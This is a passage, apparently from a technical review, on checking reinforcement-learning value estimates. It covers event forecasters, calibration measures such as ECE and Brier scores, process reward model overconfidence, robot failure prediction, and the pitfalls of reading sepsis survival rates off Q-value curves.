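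| Event | Typical error, policy's action | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, policy's action | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 1.0 | 12 | 44 |
| Pick-up | 1.0 | 1.0 | 18 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 1.3 | 23 | 21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| Blocked by traffic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 28 | 48 |
| Moving | 2.2 | 2.4 | 28 | 78 |

The forecasts were usually accurate, but a few were badly wrong, especially for actions the policy would not choose, which matter when someone asks why the policy rejected an alternative. The small error for running out of fuel is also weak evidence of accuracy. If the true chance were 1% at one of the 30 steps and zero at the others, a forecaster that always output zero would have about the same typical error, 0.2 percentage points.

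Most errors were underestimates. The forecasts started at zero, and those for longer horizons could improve only after those for shorter horizons had improved. Training the forecasters took five million steps, ten times as many as training the policy.

### A robot that forecasts its own sensors

The same learning rules work for any signal an agent can measure. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, used sensor readings in place of rewards. "Nexting" is a term from psychology for the way people and animals constantly predict what will happen to them next.

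The robot followed the walls of a pen about two metres wide, passing a lamp once per lap of about 40 seconds. It learned 2,160 forecasts at once, four for each of 53 sensors and 487 features computed from them. The four forecasts used discount factors of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875, which at ten steps per second correspond to timescales of roughly 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds.

Each forecast is a discounted sum of future readings, so a correct one rises before the signal does. Suppose a light will come on in two seconds, or 20 time steps, and stay on. The 8-second forecast should already be at 0.9875²⁰, or 78%, of its final level, and the 2-second forecast at 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The University of Alberta's *Nexting on a Reinforcement-Learning Robot* reports that the learned forecasts for the light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left, with a lead of several seconds.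 When Modayil and colleagues aligned 100 laps at the moment the sensor reached its maximum, the average forecast closely matched the discounted sum of the readings that followed.

The researchers also calculated the best forecasts that the same features could have given with hindsight. The robot did most of its learning in the first 30 minutes, and by the end of the run, after 3 hours and 20 minutes, its forecasts were almost as accurate as these. Even the best possible forecasts had some error, which only better features could reduce. The robot's forecasts temporarily got worse when it stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, because it had rarely sensed the light staying on. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, describes a later version that updated 6,000 forecasts ten times a second.

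This is strong evidence that value-learning methods can forecast observable events, at least over a few seconds and on a familiar route. It doesn't show what a decision-making agent's value contains, because the robot moved by a fixed wall-following rule and never used the forecasts to choose an action.

### Future events in OpenAI Five's hidden state

OpenAI Five did choose its actions, and over much longer horizons. It played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including games that its opponents abandoned. OpenAI trained it with PPO, using a discount factor so close to 1 that rewards many minutes away still counted.

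Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for forecasts in the network's hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next as memory. They trained small, separate networks, called decoders, to predict later events from these numbers. The events included destroying a tower, losing a building, killing an opponent, dying and winning the game.

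The label for an event such as destroying a tower is 1 just before it happens and is multiplied by 1 − 1/900 for each step further back. At about 7.5 steps per second, an event one minute away has a label of about 0.6. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so the labels accounted for later events by bootstrapping from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice, just as value targets do for later rewards.

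Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. They measured recall, the share of events that the decoders predicted, and F1, which also penalises false alarms. Performance on the team's own objectives peaked at version 10,000 of the agent, while performance on the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. Later versions also allowed correct predictions further ahead, and Raiman and colleagues put the planning horizon at 30 to 90 seconds.

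In one game against OG, the world champions, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and the towers were close to destruction 55 seconds later. By then the decoders were also predicting attacks inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In a second game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base but stopped predicting it when an opponent came to defend the tower.

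Such predictions don't require a plan, because a team walking towards a tower will probably attack it, and the hidden state includes information about where the players are. A decoder given only the current positions might do nearly as well, so comparing the two would show how much the agent's memory adds. The predictions improved during training, which suggests that the hidden state came to hold more than the raw input, but later versions of the agent may also have played more predictably.

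### Does the value rest on the forecast?

Suppose the agent in the two-state example overestimates the risky action's value as 3. A separate forecaster correctly predicts a 50% chance of receiving 4 at the second step, which makes the action worth 1.8. This forecast doesn't explain why the agent assigned a value of 3. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) raise this objection to explaining an agent's preferences with forecasts that the agent may not use.

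One approach computes the value from the forecasts. One network predicts the future totals of features that people have chosen, such as the damage each type of unit will do to each base in a strategy game. A second network, the combining function, takes only these forecasts as input and outputs a Q-value. Errors in the Q-value train only the combining function, while the first network learns only to predict its features. Training therefore does not push a forecast of damage to encode something else.

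The restriction didn't hurt performance. In cartpole and a spacecraft-landing game, the agents matched ordinary DQN agents by the end of training, over ten runs. In the strategy game, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games. Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with Monte Carlo runs of the agent's own policy, and the errors were small by the end of training in all three games.

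The forecasts helped explain mistakes. In one strategy game, the agent lost its bottom base after barely defending it. Its forecasts showed that a stronger defence would protect the base, but the combining function gave more weight to the damage the agent was forecast to do at the top. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training. In cartpole, the agent correctly moved away from the right edge of the track but drove off the left edge in the mirror-image state, because it gave too much weight to the angle of the pole.

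This design answers the objection for the forecasts as a group, because they are the combining function's only inputs. How to divide the credit among them is less certain. Suppose the function multiplies the chance of winning by the prize. One action has a chance of 0.5 and a prize of 4, so its value is 2, and another has a chance of 0.2 and a prize of 2, so its value is 0.4. Integrated gradients, the method Lin and colleagues use, credits 0.9 of the 1.6 difference to the chance and 0.7 to the prize. Changing the chance first and then the prize credits 0.6 to the chance and 1.0 to the prize, which also adds up to 1.6. The design also requires someone to choose features that are meaningful and sufficient for good play.

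Towers and colleagues' agents pass the same test more simply, because their Q-value is the sum of the forecasts. If the second number in (0, 1.8) dropped to zero, the agent would choose the safe action. However, this explains only the retrained agent. The original DQN agent's Q-values may be similar but reflect rewards at different times.

The agent never reads its belief map, so deleting the map would leave every Q-value and action unchanged. When Q-values are stored in a table, the map is still a faithful record of the experience behind each one, because both went through the same updates. For deep networks the record is only approximate, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

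Ruggeri and colleagues' forecasters have no such link, because they learn about the policy after its training. For the undertrained blackjack agent, they would report the true chance of going bust, not the agent's inflated estimate. The same limitation applies to *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses language models to answer questions about an agent that controls water tanks. It splits the expected return by time and by type of reward, but gets the numbers by simulating the future, which avoids retraining the agent. Its best accuracy figure, 97.5%, is the share of questions that it matched to the right type of explanation, so it doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts are. Separate forecasts can still expose an error in the value. If they add up to 1.8 and the critic outputs 3, the critic is 1.2 too high, regardless of which future its estimate is based on.

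Raiman and colleagues' decoders fall in between, because they read the hidden state that the agent carries forward, but the agent may not use it as the decoders do. Researchers could test this by changing the hidden state until the decoder no longer predicts an attack on a tower, then checking whether the team still attacks and whether the value estimate changes. They would also need to make equally large changes in other directions, because almost any large change to the hidden state could alter what the agent does.

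## Calibration against final outcomes

A critic's value estimates are calibrated if, among cases given the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Checking this requires only a record of what the critic predicted and how each episode ended, whereas replaying states, editing them and training extra forecasts all require some control over the agent or its environment.

For success-or-failure rewards, where the value is a chance of success, let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration then means

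Pr(Y = 1 | V̂ = v) = v

for every number v that the critic outputs. For general returns, the condition is E[G | V̂ = v] = v. If the critic outputs 10 in many different states, the returns that follow should average 10, with the same rewards and discount factor as in training. (A related condition, Bellman calibration, uses the reward plus the next estimate in place of the full return.) Exact values are always calibrated, but calibrated values needn't be exact.

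### Measuring calibration

Suppose a critic predicts 0.8 in 100 states, and 60 of them lead to success. The critic's prediction is 0.2 too high. If the states come from 100 separate episodes and the true success rate is 0.8, the standard error is 0.04, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If they come from ten episodes with ten states each, there are only ten independent outcomes. The standard error is then 0.13, and the gap could be due to chance.

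A reliability curve repeats this comparison over the whole range of predictions. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plot each bin's success rate against its average prediction. A calibrated critic's curve follows the diagonal, and an overestimating critic's curve lies below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) |f̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

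Bin k holds nₖ of the N predictions, with average prediction f̄ₖ and success rate ȳₖ. If the same critic also predicts 0.3 in another 100 states, of which 30 succeed, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, which lowers the ECE. Small bins can raise it, since even when the true success probability is 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 will differ from the success rate of 25 independent cases by about 0.08 on average.

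The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. It splits into two parts. With F for the prediction and η(F) for the success rate among cases given that prediction,

E[(F − Y)²] = E[(F − η(F))²] + E[η(F)(1 − η(F))].

The part containing F − η(F) measures miscalibration. The rest measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same prediction, and it is small when the predictions separate successes from failures. In the bin at 0.8, where 60% of cases succeed, each success contributes 0.04 and each failure 0.64, for an average of 0.28. Of this, 0.2² = 0.04 comes from miscalibration and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 from mixed outcomes.

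The same split holds for general returns, with the variance of the return in place of η(1 − η). In the two-state example where errors occur a quarter of the time at B, even the exact prediction of 1.35 for the risky action has an average squared error of 3.04, so a squared error is hard to interpret without a baseline.

The table shows what happens to these measures when the predictions for the 200 states change.

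| Predictions for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Ranks the groups correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.245 | yes |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.2475 | no |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 | yes |
| 0.36 and 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.276 | yes |

Overall, 90 of the 200 states lead to success, so a constant prediction of 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the groups. The last row squares the calibrated predictions of 0.6 and 0.3. Squaring keeps their ranking, as any increasing function does, but makes them miscalibrated. If a rule stops a robot whenever its predicted chance of success falls below 0.5, the squared prediction of 0.36 would stop it in states where it succeeds 60% of the time.

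### A Brier score for every step

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, apply these ideas to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The outcome is known only at the end of an episode, but a useful warning has to come earlier. They therefore define a sequential Brier score for each step t,

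BS(t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²],

where hₜ is everything observed up to that step and f is the predicted chance of success.

They also prove that the expected squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the expected outcome, as with the language-model critics trained on final outcomes. If R is the total undiscounted reward of the episode, the best prediction is E[R | hₜ], which equals the reward already collected plus the Q-value of what remains. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, nothing has been collected before then, so the best predictor is the policy's own value function.

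The theorem also covers other rewards, but for those it concerns the expected total. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues define success more generally as a total above some threshold, and the expected total doesn't determine the probability of success. For example, a certain total of 2 has the same expectation as an even chance of 4 or 0, but the probability of exceeding 3 is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second.

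Because the best predictor is a value function, TD learning can train it. The usual approach fits the final label Y at every step. Their method, TDQC, fits each prediction to the next one and uses the label only at the last step T:

Σₜ [f(hₜ) − f⁻(hₜ₊₁)]² + [f(h_T) − Y]², with t running from 1 to T − 1.

Here f⁻ is a target network, as in DQN. With few episodes, TD learning can do better than fitting to final labels because it combines evidence from episodes that pass through similar states. Suppose a robot can approach a cup from the left or the right, and both approaches lead to the same grasp. Four episodes start on the left and one succeeds, while 96 start on the right and 49 succeed. A predictor fitted to final labels estimates a 0.25 chance of success for the left approach, from only four episodes. A TD predictor uses all 100 episodes to estimate that the grasp succeeds half the time,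 and passes that 0.5 back to both approaches.

Combining the episodes helps only if the grasp is the same in all of them. If the left approach leaves a looser grip that the predictor does not detect, combining them hides that difference, and 0.25 may be the more accurate estimate.

### Results on simulated and real robots

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested four robot policies on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and two of the policies on recorded data from real robot arms. The WidowX data has 532 episodes of eight tasks, and the Franka data has 780 episodes of 13 tasks. They trained predictors on some tasks, tested them on others, and averaged the results over 21 random splits.

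The main baseline was SAFE, an earlier failure detector that uses the policy's hidden state. Other predictors used only the probabilities the policy assigned to its actions. These probabilities don't directly measure the chance of success. A robot moving an empty gripper may be equally likely to open or close it, because the choice doesn't matter, and still be certain to succeed. For OpenVLA on the simulated tasks, the plain average of the action probabilities had a Brier score of 0.364, while a TD predictor trained on such probabilities scored 0.197.

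The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks for predictors with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

| Policy and robot | Hidden state, final labels (SAFE) | Hidden state, TD | Action probabilities, final labels | Action probabilities, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
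| π₀-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
| π₀, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Across 17 comparisons on unseen tasks, including those for a simpler network without memory, TD had the lower Brier score in 15. Some of the gaps are much smaller than the variation between splits. The comparison with SAFE is also biased towards TD, because Francis-Meretzki and colleagues chose SAFE's settings for how well it ranked episodes and the TD settings for the Brier score.

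The scores for UniVLA are low, but a constant prediction would do better than any predictor in its row. The policy succeeded in 90.6% of its simulated episodes, so always predicting 0.906 would score 0.906 × 0.094 = 0.085. One possible reason the predictors did worse is that the researchers weighted the training losses to make up for the imbalance between successes and failures. Full weighting would turn a true chance of 90.6% into a prediction of 50%. On the real arms, where about half the recorded episodes succeeded, a constant prediction would score about 0.25, and the TD predictors clearly beat it.

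Improving the Brier score did not always improve ranking, as measured by AUC. With the hidden state as input, TD improved the Brier score for five of the six policy-robot pairs but improved the AUC for only three. For UniVLA, the Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.100 while the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

Scores over time also need careful interpretation, because episode length can reveal the outcome. A simulated episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed one runs to the limit of 520 steps. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare predictions at the same fraction of each episode. The halfway point is step 260 in a failure but step 150 in a success that took 300 steps, so a predictor could tell them apart just by counting steps. Counting steps wouldn't help with the real-robot episodes, because all episodes of a task have the same length.

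### Process reward models overestimate success

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's partial answer. Developers use the scores to choose between answers, and many read them as chances of success. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model repeatedly continue its own partial answers, then compared how often the continuations succeeded with the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest small open reward models.

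The scores were usually too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. On MATH500, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.279 for the weakest Llama model and 0.098 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the harder AIME problems, the Qwen model's ECE rose to 0.355.

Some training labels would make a reward model overestimate the chance of success even if it fitted them perfectly. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common labelling method that gives a step the label 1 if any of several continuations succeeds. If each of eight continuations has a 30% chance of success, 94% of such steps get the label 1.

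Overestimation matters when the score decides how much computing to spend. If one answer is right with probability p, the number of independent answers needed for a chance C of at least one right answer is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.99, a score of 0.8 calls for three answers. If the true chance is 0.1, three answers contain a right one only 27% of the time, and the developer would need 44. Park and colleagues ran this scheme with a limit of 64 answers. On MATH500, the weakest Llama model got 22.6% of problems right with one answer and 47.6% with the best-scored of 64. With uncalibrated scores, the scheme nearly always stopped after one answer and reached 22.8%. With calibrated scores, it reached 46.2% using 64% of the full budget.

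### Three ways to correct the scores

The simplest corrections apply one function to every score, for example by shrinking all scores towards the middle. They can't work when the same score corresponds to different success rates on different kinds of problems. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 60% success rate on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, no function of the score alone can return both rates.

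Park and colleagues instead retrain the reward model's output layer, which also has information about the problem and the partial answer. They use quantile regression, which predicts levels that the true success rate should fall below in a given share of similar cases. For a success rate p and a prediction r of the β-quantile, the loss is

β max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which pushes the prediction down until only about 10% of the success rates lie below it. The computing scheme uses this cautious prediction, but the calibration measures use the median, which can differ greatly from the average that calibration requires. If 60% of similar partial answers never succeed and 40% always do, the median success rate is 0 and the average is 0.4.

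Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, point out two weaknesses of quantile regression. Developers have to choose the quantile levels before training, and the predictions can cross, so that the 20% quantile comes out below the 10% quantile. Their alternative uses optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, this means matching the values in order, from lowest to highest. They train a network to produce such a map for each partial answer from the reward model's hidden state. The map gives every quantile at once, and because it preserves order, the quantiles can't cross.

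Both methods need measured success rates from the language model that will write the answers. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. It gives the reward model 20 output heads and trains another network to weight them by how well they fit held-out data. Because the heads may all have been trained on a stronger model's answers, the method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is the head's prediction, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two heads with equal weight predict 0.8 and 0.6, the head predicting 0.6 gets 98% of the weight and the final score is 0.604.

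This correction depends on the heads disagreeing. If all 20 predict 0.8 because they learned from the same strong model, the score stays at 0.8 however weak the new model is.

The table gives average errors before and after correction. The averages for Park and colleagues and for Ma and colleagues cover the same six language models and use the same reward model. Qiao and colleagues tested on four image question sets (MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and MMStar), and their "before" figures come from a separately trained standard reward model.

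| Method | Test problems | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression (Park and colleagues) | MATH500 | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.168 | 0.108 |
| Quantile regression (Park and colleagues) | AIME | 0.307 | 0.056 | 0.377 | 0.069 |
| Optimal transport (Ma and colleagues) | MATH500 | 0.239 | 0.126 | 0.280 | 0.093 |
| Optimal transport (Ma and colleagues) | AIME | 0.576 | 0.205 | 0.662 | 0.325 |
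| Bayesian weighting (Qiao and colleagues) | Four image sets | 0.209 | 0.173 | 0.257 | 0.186 |

These Brier scores compare predictions with measured success rates rather than single outcomes, so they cannot be compared with the robot results. If the true success probability is 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25 against single outcomes but, on average, about 0.016 against rates measured from 16 continuations.

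All three methods reduced the average error, but the table doesn't show which is best. Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues report very different starting errors, even though both used the same problems and reward model. Ma and colleagues also ran their own version of quantile regression, which reduced the AIME Brier score to 0.297, compared with 0.205 for optimal transport. Part of that gap may arise because they scored optimal transport by its mean prediction and quantile regression by its median, and the mean minimises squared error. Their MATH500 results include problems used in training, so the AIME results are the fairer test.

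A low error can also be easy to get when a model almost always fails. On AIME, quantile regression cut the Brier score for the weakest Llama model from 0.194 to 0.003, but that model gets only 0.4% of these problems right with one answer, so always predicting zero would probably do about as well. A correction can also increase the error. With a different reward model, ReasonEval-7B, optimal transport raised the Brier score for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

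### Calibrated for one policy at a time

The chance of success depends on who finishes the answer. Qiao and colleagues write the error of a score r as a sum, with q₁ for the success rate of the model that produced the training labels and q₂ for that of the model now in use:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 0.8, the labelling model finishes correctly 75% of the time, and the new model does so 30% of the time. The score is then 0.5 too high for the new model. Only 0.05 of that error is the reward model's failure to fit its labels. The other 0.45 comes from the change of policy, and more training on the same labels would not remove it.

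Their measurements fit this account. When the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, the errors centred on zero. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finished the answers, the scores were too high on average, even on a familiar type of problem.

A score that depends only on the text can't be calibrated for both models, because they have different success rates on the same partial answers. A calibrated score's average must equal the success rate, but a text-only score has the same average for both models. The score therefore needs information about the policy, which is why Shan and colleagues gave their critic the policy's size and success rate.

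Using the predictions to choose actions also changes the policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues let a simulated robot try ten candidate actions at each step and take the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, the robot succeeded 55% of the time with the TD predictor and 50% with one trained on final labels. Both rates were higher than without the search, so predictions calibrated for the original policy would be too low on average for the new one.

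Predictions can degrade more when the task or the robot changes. A TD predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated episodes had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which always scores 0.25. A predictor trained on the arm's own episodes scored 0.192.

### Calibrated estimates that move at the wrong time

A critic can be perfectly calibrated without responding to anything that happens in an episode. Suppose a robot carries glasses in easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and in hard ones, where it succeeds 10% of the time. Both kinds are equally common, and all episodes have the same length. Every failure in an easy task happens because the robot drops a glass halfway through. A critic that outputs 0.9 throughout every easy task and 0.1 throughout every hard one has an ECE of zero at every step. Its Brier score is 0.09, much better than the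 0.25 of a constant prediction of 0.5. But it still outputs 0.9 after the robot drops a glass in an easy task, when the true chance of success is zero.

A critic that reacts to the drop 20 steps late is calibrated too. During the delay it outputs 0.9 in every easy episode, and 90% of those episodes end in success. Its Brier score for the easy tasks is 0.09 during those steps, whereas an exact critic would score 0. But someone who sees only the 0.09 can't tell whether the critic was late or the outcome was still uncertain.

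Francis-Meretzki and colleagues show traces in which predictions change at plausible times. In one successful episode, the predicted chance of failure rises around step 140, when the robot gets stuck trying to drop a can into a basket, and falls after it recovers around step 275. In their examples, predictors trained on final labels respond more smoothly, similar to the value flattening in language-model critics. These are selected episodes, and neither the Brier score nor the ECE measures whether such changes are typical.

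Recorded outcomes can test whether a value function tracks changes in state if researchers group them by event as well as by prediction. In the easy tasks, they would compare states just after a drop with states at the same step where the robot still holds the glass. The flat critic and the late critic both predict 0.9 for each group, but the success rate is 0% after a drop and 100% when the robot still holds the glass.

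## Calibration when the policy cannot be run

The calibration checks described so far compare a policy's predicted outcomes with its actual outcomes. Hospitals can't do this for a treatment policy that an agent has learned from patient records, because nobody would let an untested policy treat patients just to measure its results. The records show only what happened when doctors made the decisions. The doctors' policy is called the behaviour policy, and the learned one is called the target policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from the behaviour policy's data.

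### Reading survival off a curve

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, introduced a way to convert a learned policy's value into a mortality rate. They used records of 17,898 patients and set the reward at 15 for survival and −15 for death. They first used SARSA to estimate Q-values for the doctors' decisions. They then sorted the decisions made for 3,580 held-out patients into bins by Q-value and calculated the share in each bin that belonged to patients who died. This gave a curve linking expected return to mortality, from which they read the mortality for the learned policy's estimated return.

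The doctors' average return of 9.87 corresponded to a mortality of 13.9%, close to the actual 13.7%. The best learned policy had an estimated return of 10.73, which corresponded to a mortality of 11.2%. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better treatment could lower mortality by 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points.

Other papers used the method, sometimes with survival in place of mortality. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the first 24 hours of sepsis in 6,660 patients. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an agent that learns from the doctors' choices when organ failure is mild. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) compared policies trained on seven different rewards.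 *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) used the method for mechanical ventilation as well as sepsis.

| Study | Final reward | Doctors' return | Survival read off | Learned policy's return | Survival read off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | ±15 | 9.87 | 86.1% | 10.73 | 88.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | ±25 | 13.19 | 81.3% | 52.47 | 84.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | ±24 | 14.11 | 83.3% | 23.63 | 97.8% |
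| Yu and Huang | none | −0.03 | 85.5% | 0.23 | 88.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, ventilation | – | – | 81.7% | – | 87.6% |

### Why the reading can fail

Suppose the only reward is 15 for survival and −15 for death, without discounting. If a patient's chance of survival is p, the correct value is

V = 15p − 15(1 − p) = 15(2p − 1).

An exact value of 9 therefore means an 80% chance of survival, and no curve is needed. The curve helps when the doctors' Q-values are inexact, because it replaces them with observed rates. But it corrects only the errors in those Q-values, and the learned policy's value comes from another estimate with its own errors.

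Suppose a learned policy makes exactly the same decisions as the doctors, whose patients survive 80% of the time. The SARSA estimate for the doctors is 9, which is correct. The estimate for the learned policy is 12, because its training took a maximum over noisy scores. On the curve, 12 corresponds to 90% survival, so the policy seems to halve deaths without changing any treatment.

The value of 52.47 that Wang and colleagues report is probably inflated in this way. Besides the final reward of ±25, their agent received smaller rewards for improvements in the SOFA organ-failure score and in blood lactate. At 81.3% survival, the final reward averages about 16, which is compatible with the doctors' value of 13.19. At 84.4%, it averages about 17. The remaining 35 would have to come from a single day's improvements in SOFA and lactate, yet even a ten-point fall in SOFA earns only 10. A survival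 rate read off at such a value therefore means little, even though 84.4% looks modest.

Wu and colleagues used two curves to convert return to survival, one for critics with 45 patient measurements as inputs and one for critics with 37. A return of 20.37 corresponds to 88.3% survival on the first curve, while a slightly lower return of 20.20 corresponds to 93.6% on the second. DQN's survival rate rose from 88.3% to 94.3%, which they attribute to the smaller set of inputs. However, its return rose by only 0.55, or about one percentage point of survival when the final reward is ±24, so most of the apparent gain comes from the change of curve. Their best result, 97.8%, would mean that better doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs could prevent 87% of the deaths that occur under the doctors' policy.

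Yu and Huang used rewards with no term for survival, only changes in clinical measures such as SOFA, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They read the results for all seven rewards off one curve. If they calculated each policy's return from its own reward, the same return could represent different improvements in different policies.

Even exact values can give a wrong survival estimate, because these studies look up survival at a single average return. Suppose survival is 50% at a return of 0, 90% at 10 and 95% at 20. Such a nonlinear relationship can occur when the return includes rewards for SOFA. If half of a policy's patients have a return of 0 and half have a return of 20, the average return is 10, so the estimated survival rate is 90%, while the true rate is 72.5%.

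The curve is also least certain at the extremes, which contain few patients. Raghu and colleagues found that mortality did not fall steadily at low returns, which they attribute to a lack of training examples there. The same problem arises at high returns when a learned policy's values exceed nearly all of the doctors' values.

### What the curve does support

The curve is useful evidence about the critic for the doctors' policy. If mortality among held-out patients falls steadily as Q-values rise, the critic separates high-risk states from low-risk ones. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses the curve only for this purpose, comparing mortality at the low and high ends of the Q-values to describe how well they separate deaths from survivals. It estimates the policy's value by another method. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, plot mortality against the total reward that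 patients collected under their doctors' care to check that a reward designed without mortality still reflects the patients' risk.

The match between 13.9% and 13.7% in the 2017 study is weaker evidence than it looks. A critic that gave every decision the same Q-value would put all decisions in one bin, and the mortality in that bin would equal the overall rate.

A steep curve doesn't show that one treatment is better than another, because patients with high Q-values may have been less ill to begin with. In that case, the curve reflects differences between patients and doesn't show that a new policy could move a given patient from a low bin to a high one.

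### Critiques and replies

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) criticises a related plot, the U-curve, which shows mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality tends to be lowest where the two doses agree, and several of the sepsis studies cite this as evidence for their policies. But a policy that picks doses at random and one that never treats anyone both produced the same shape. For the policy that never treats, the difference is the dose given, and sicker patients get higher doses. The paper recommends avoiding such ad hoc measures and asking expert clinicians to judge policies when quantitative evaluation is inconclusive. It doesn't address survival-by-Q curves directly, but severity of illness can distort both plots.

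The main alternative is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the learned policy would have been likely to produce. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the learned policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the doctors' probability of that action.

Nanayakkara and colleagues explain how an obviously bad policy can score very well on this test. Suppose a hospital has 80 mildly ill patients and 20 critically ill patients. The mildly ill get no treatment and all survive. The critically ill all get treatment, and 8 of them die. A policy that never treats anyone matches only the records of the mildly ill. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight, therefore estimates 100% survival for this policy, compared with 92% for the doctors. The records contain no information about what happens to critically ill patients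 without treatment.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) adds that such estimates can be unreliable when rewards are rare or when the learned policy differs greatly from the doctors'. Their reliability also depends on how accurately researchers can estimate the doctors' probabilities of choosing each action. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns that comparisons between learned policies and doctors can mislead when the data come from a different policy.

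Importance sampling can score a policy as worse than the doctors' when the curve shows it as better. In the ventilation results of Xu, Perera and colleagues, one learned policy had an importance-sampling score of 7.09, compared with 13.31 for the doctors, but its mortality on the curve was 13.8%, lower than the doctors' 18.3%. The study's uncertainty estimates are also unreliable. For its own sepsis policy, the estimated mortality of 14.25% is outside the published 95% interval, which starts at 14.6%.

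In 2017, Raghu and colleagues warned against comparing Q-values directly. Before using the curve, they estimated the learned policy's return with a doubly robust method, which combines a model's predictions with reweighted outcomes. Wu and colleagues did the same, as did Yu and Huang. This can reduce the inflation, but it requires records of similar decisions and doesn't fix the curve's other problems. Yu and Huang also proposed an estimator with less variance, but their upper bound on its bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, and their records have one step per hour.

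Nanayakkara considers current off-policy evaluation methods unsuited to intensive care and does not claim that either of the policies compared is better. Nanayakkara also notes that overestimated Q-values can still rank treatments correctly.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a curve with 20 bins in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, but did not use it to estimate survival under the learned policy. They describe the policy as a source of hypotheses. To compare policies, they used fitted Q-evaluation, which gave 1.94 for the learned policy and 1.84 for the doctors' policy.

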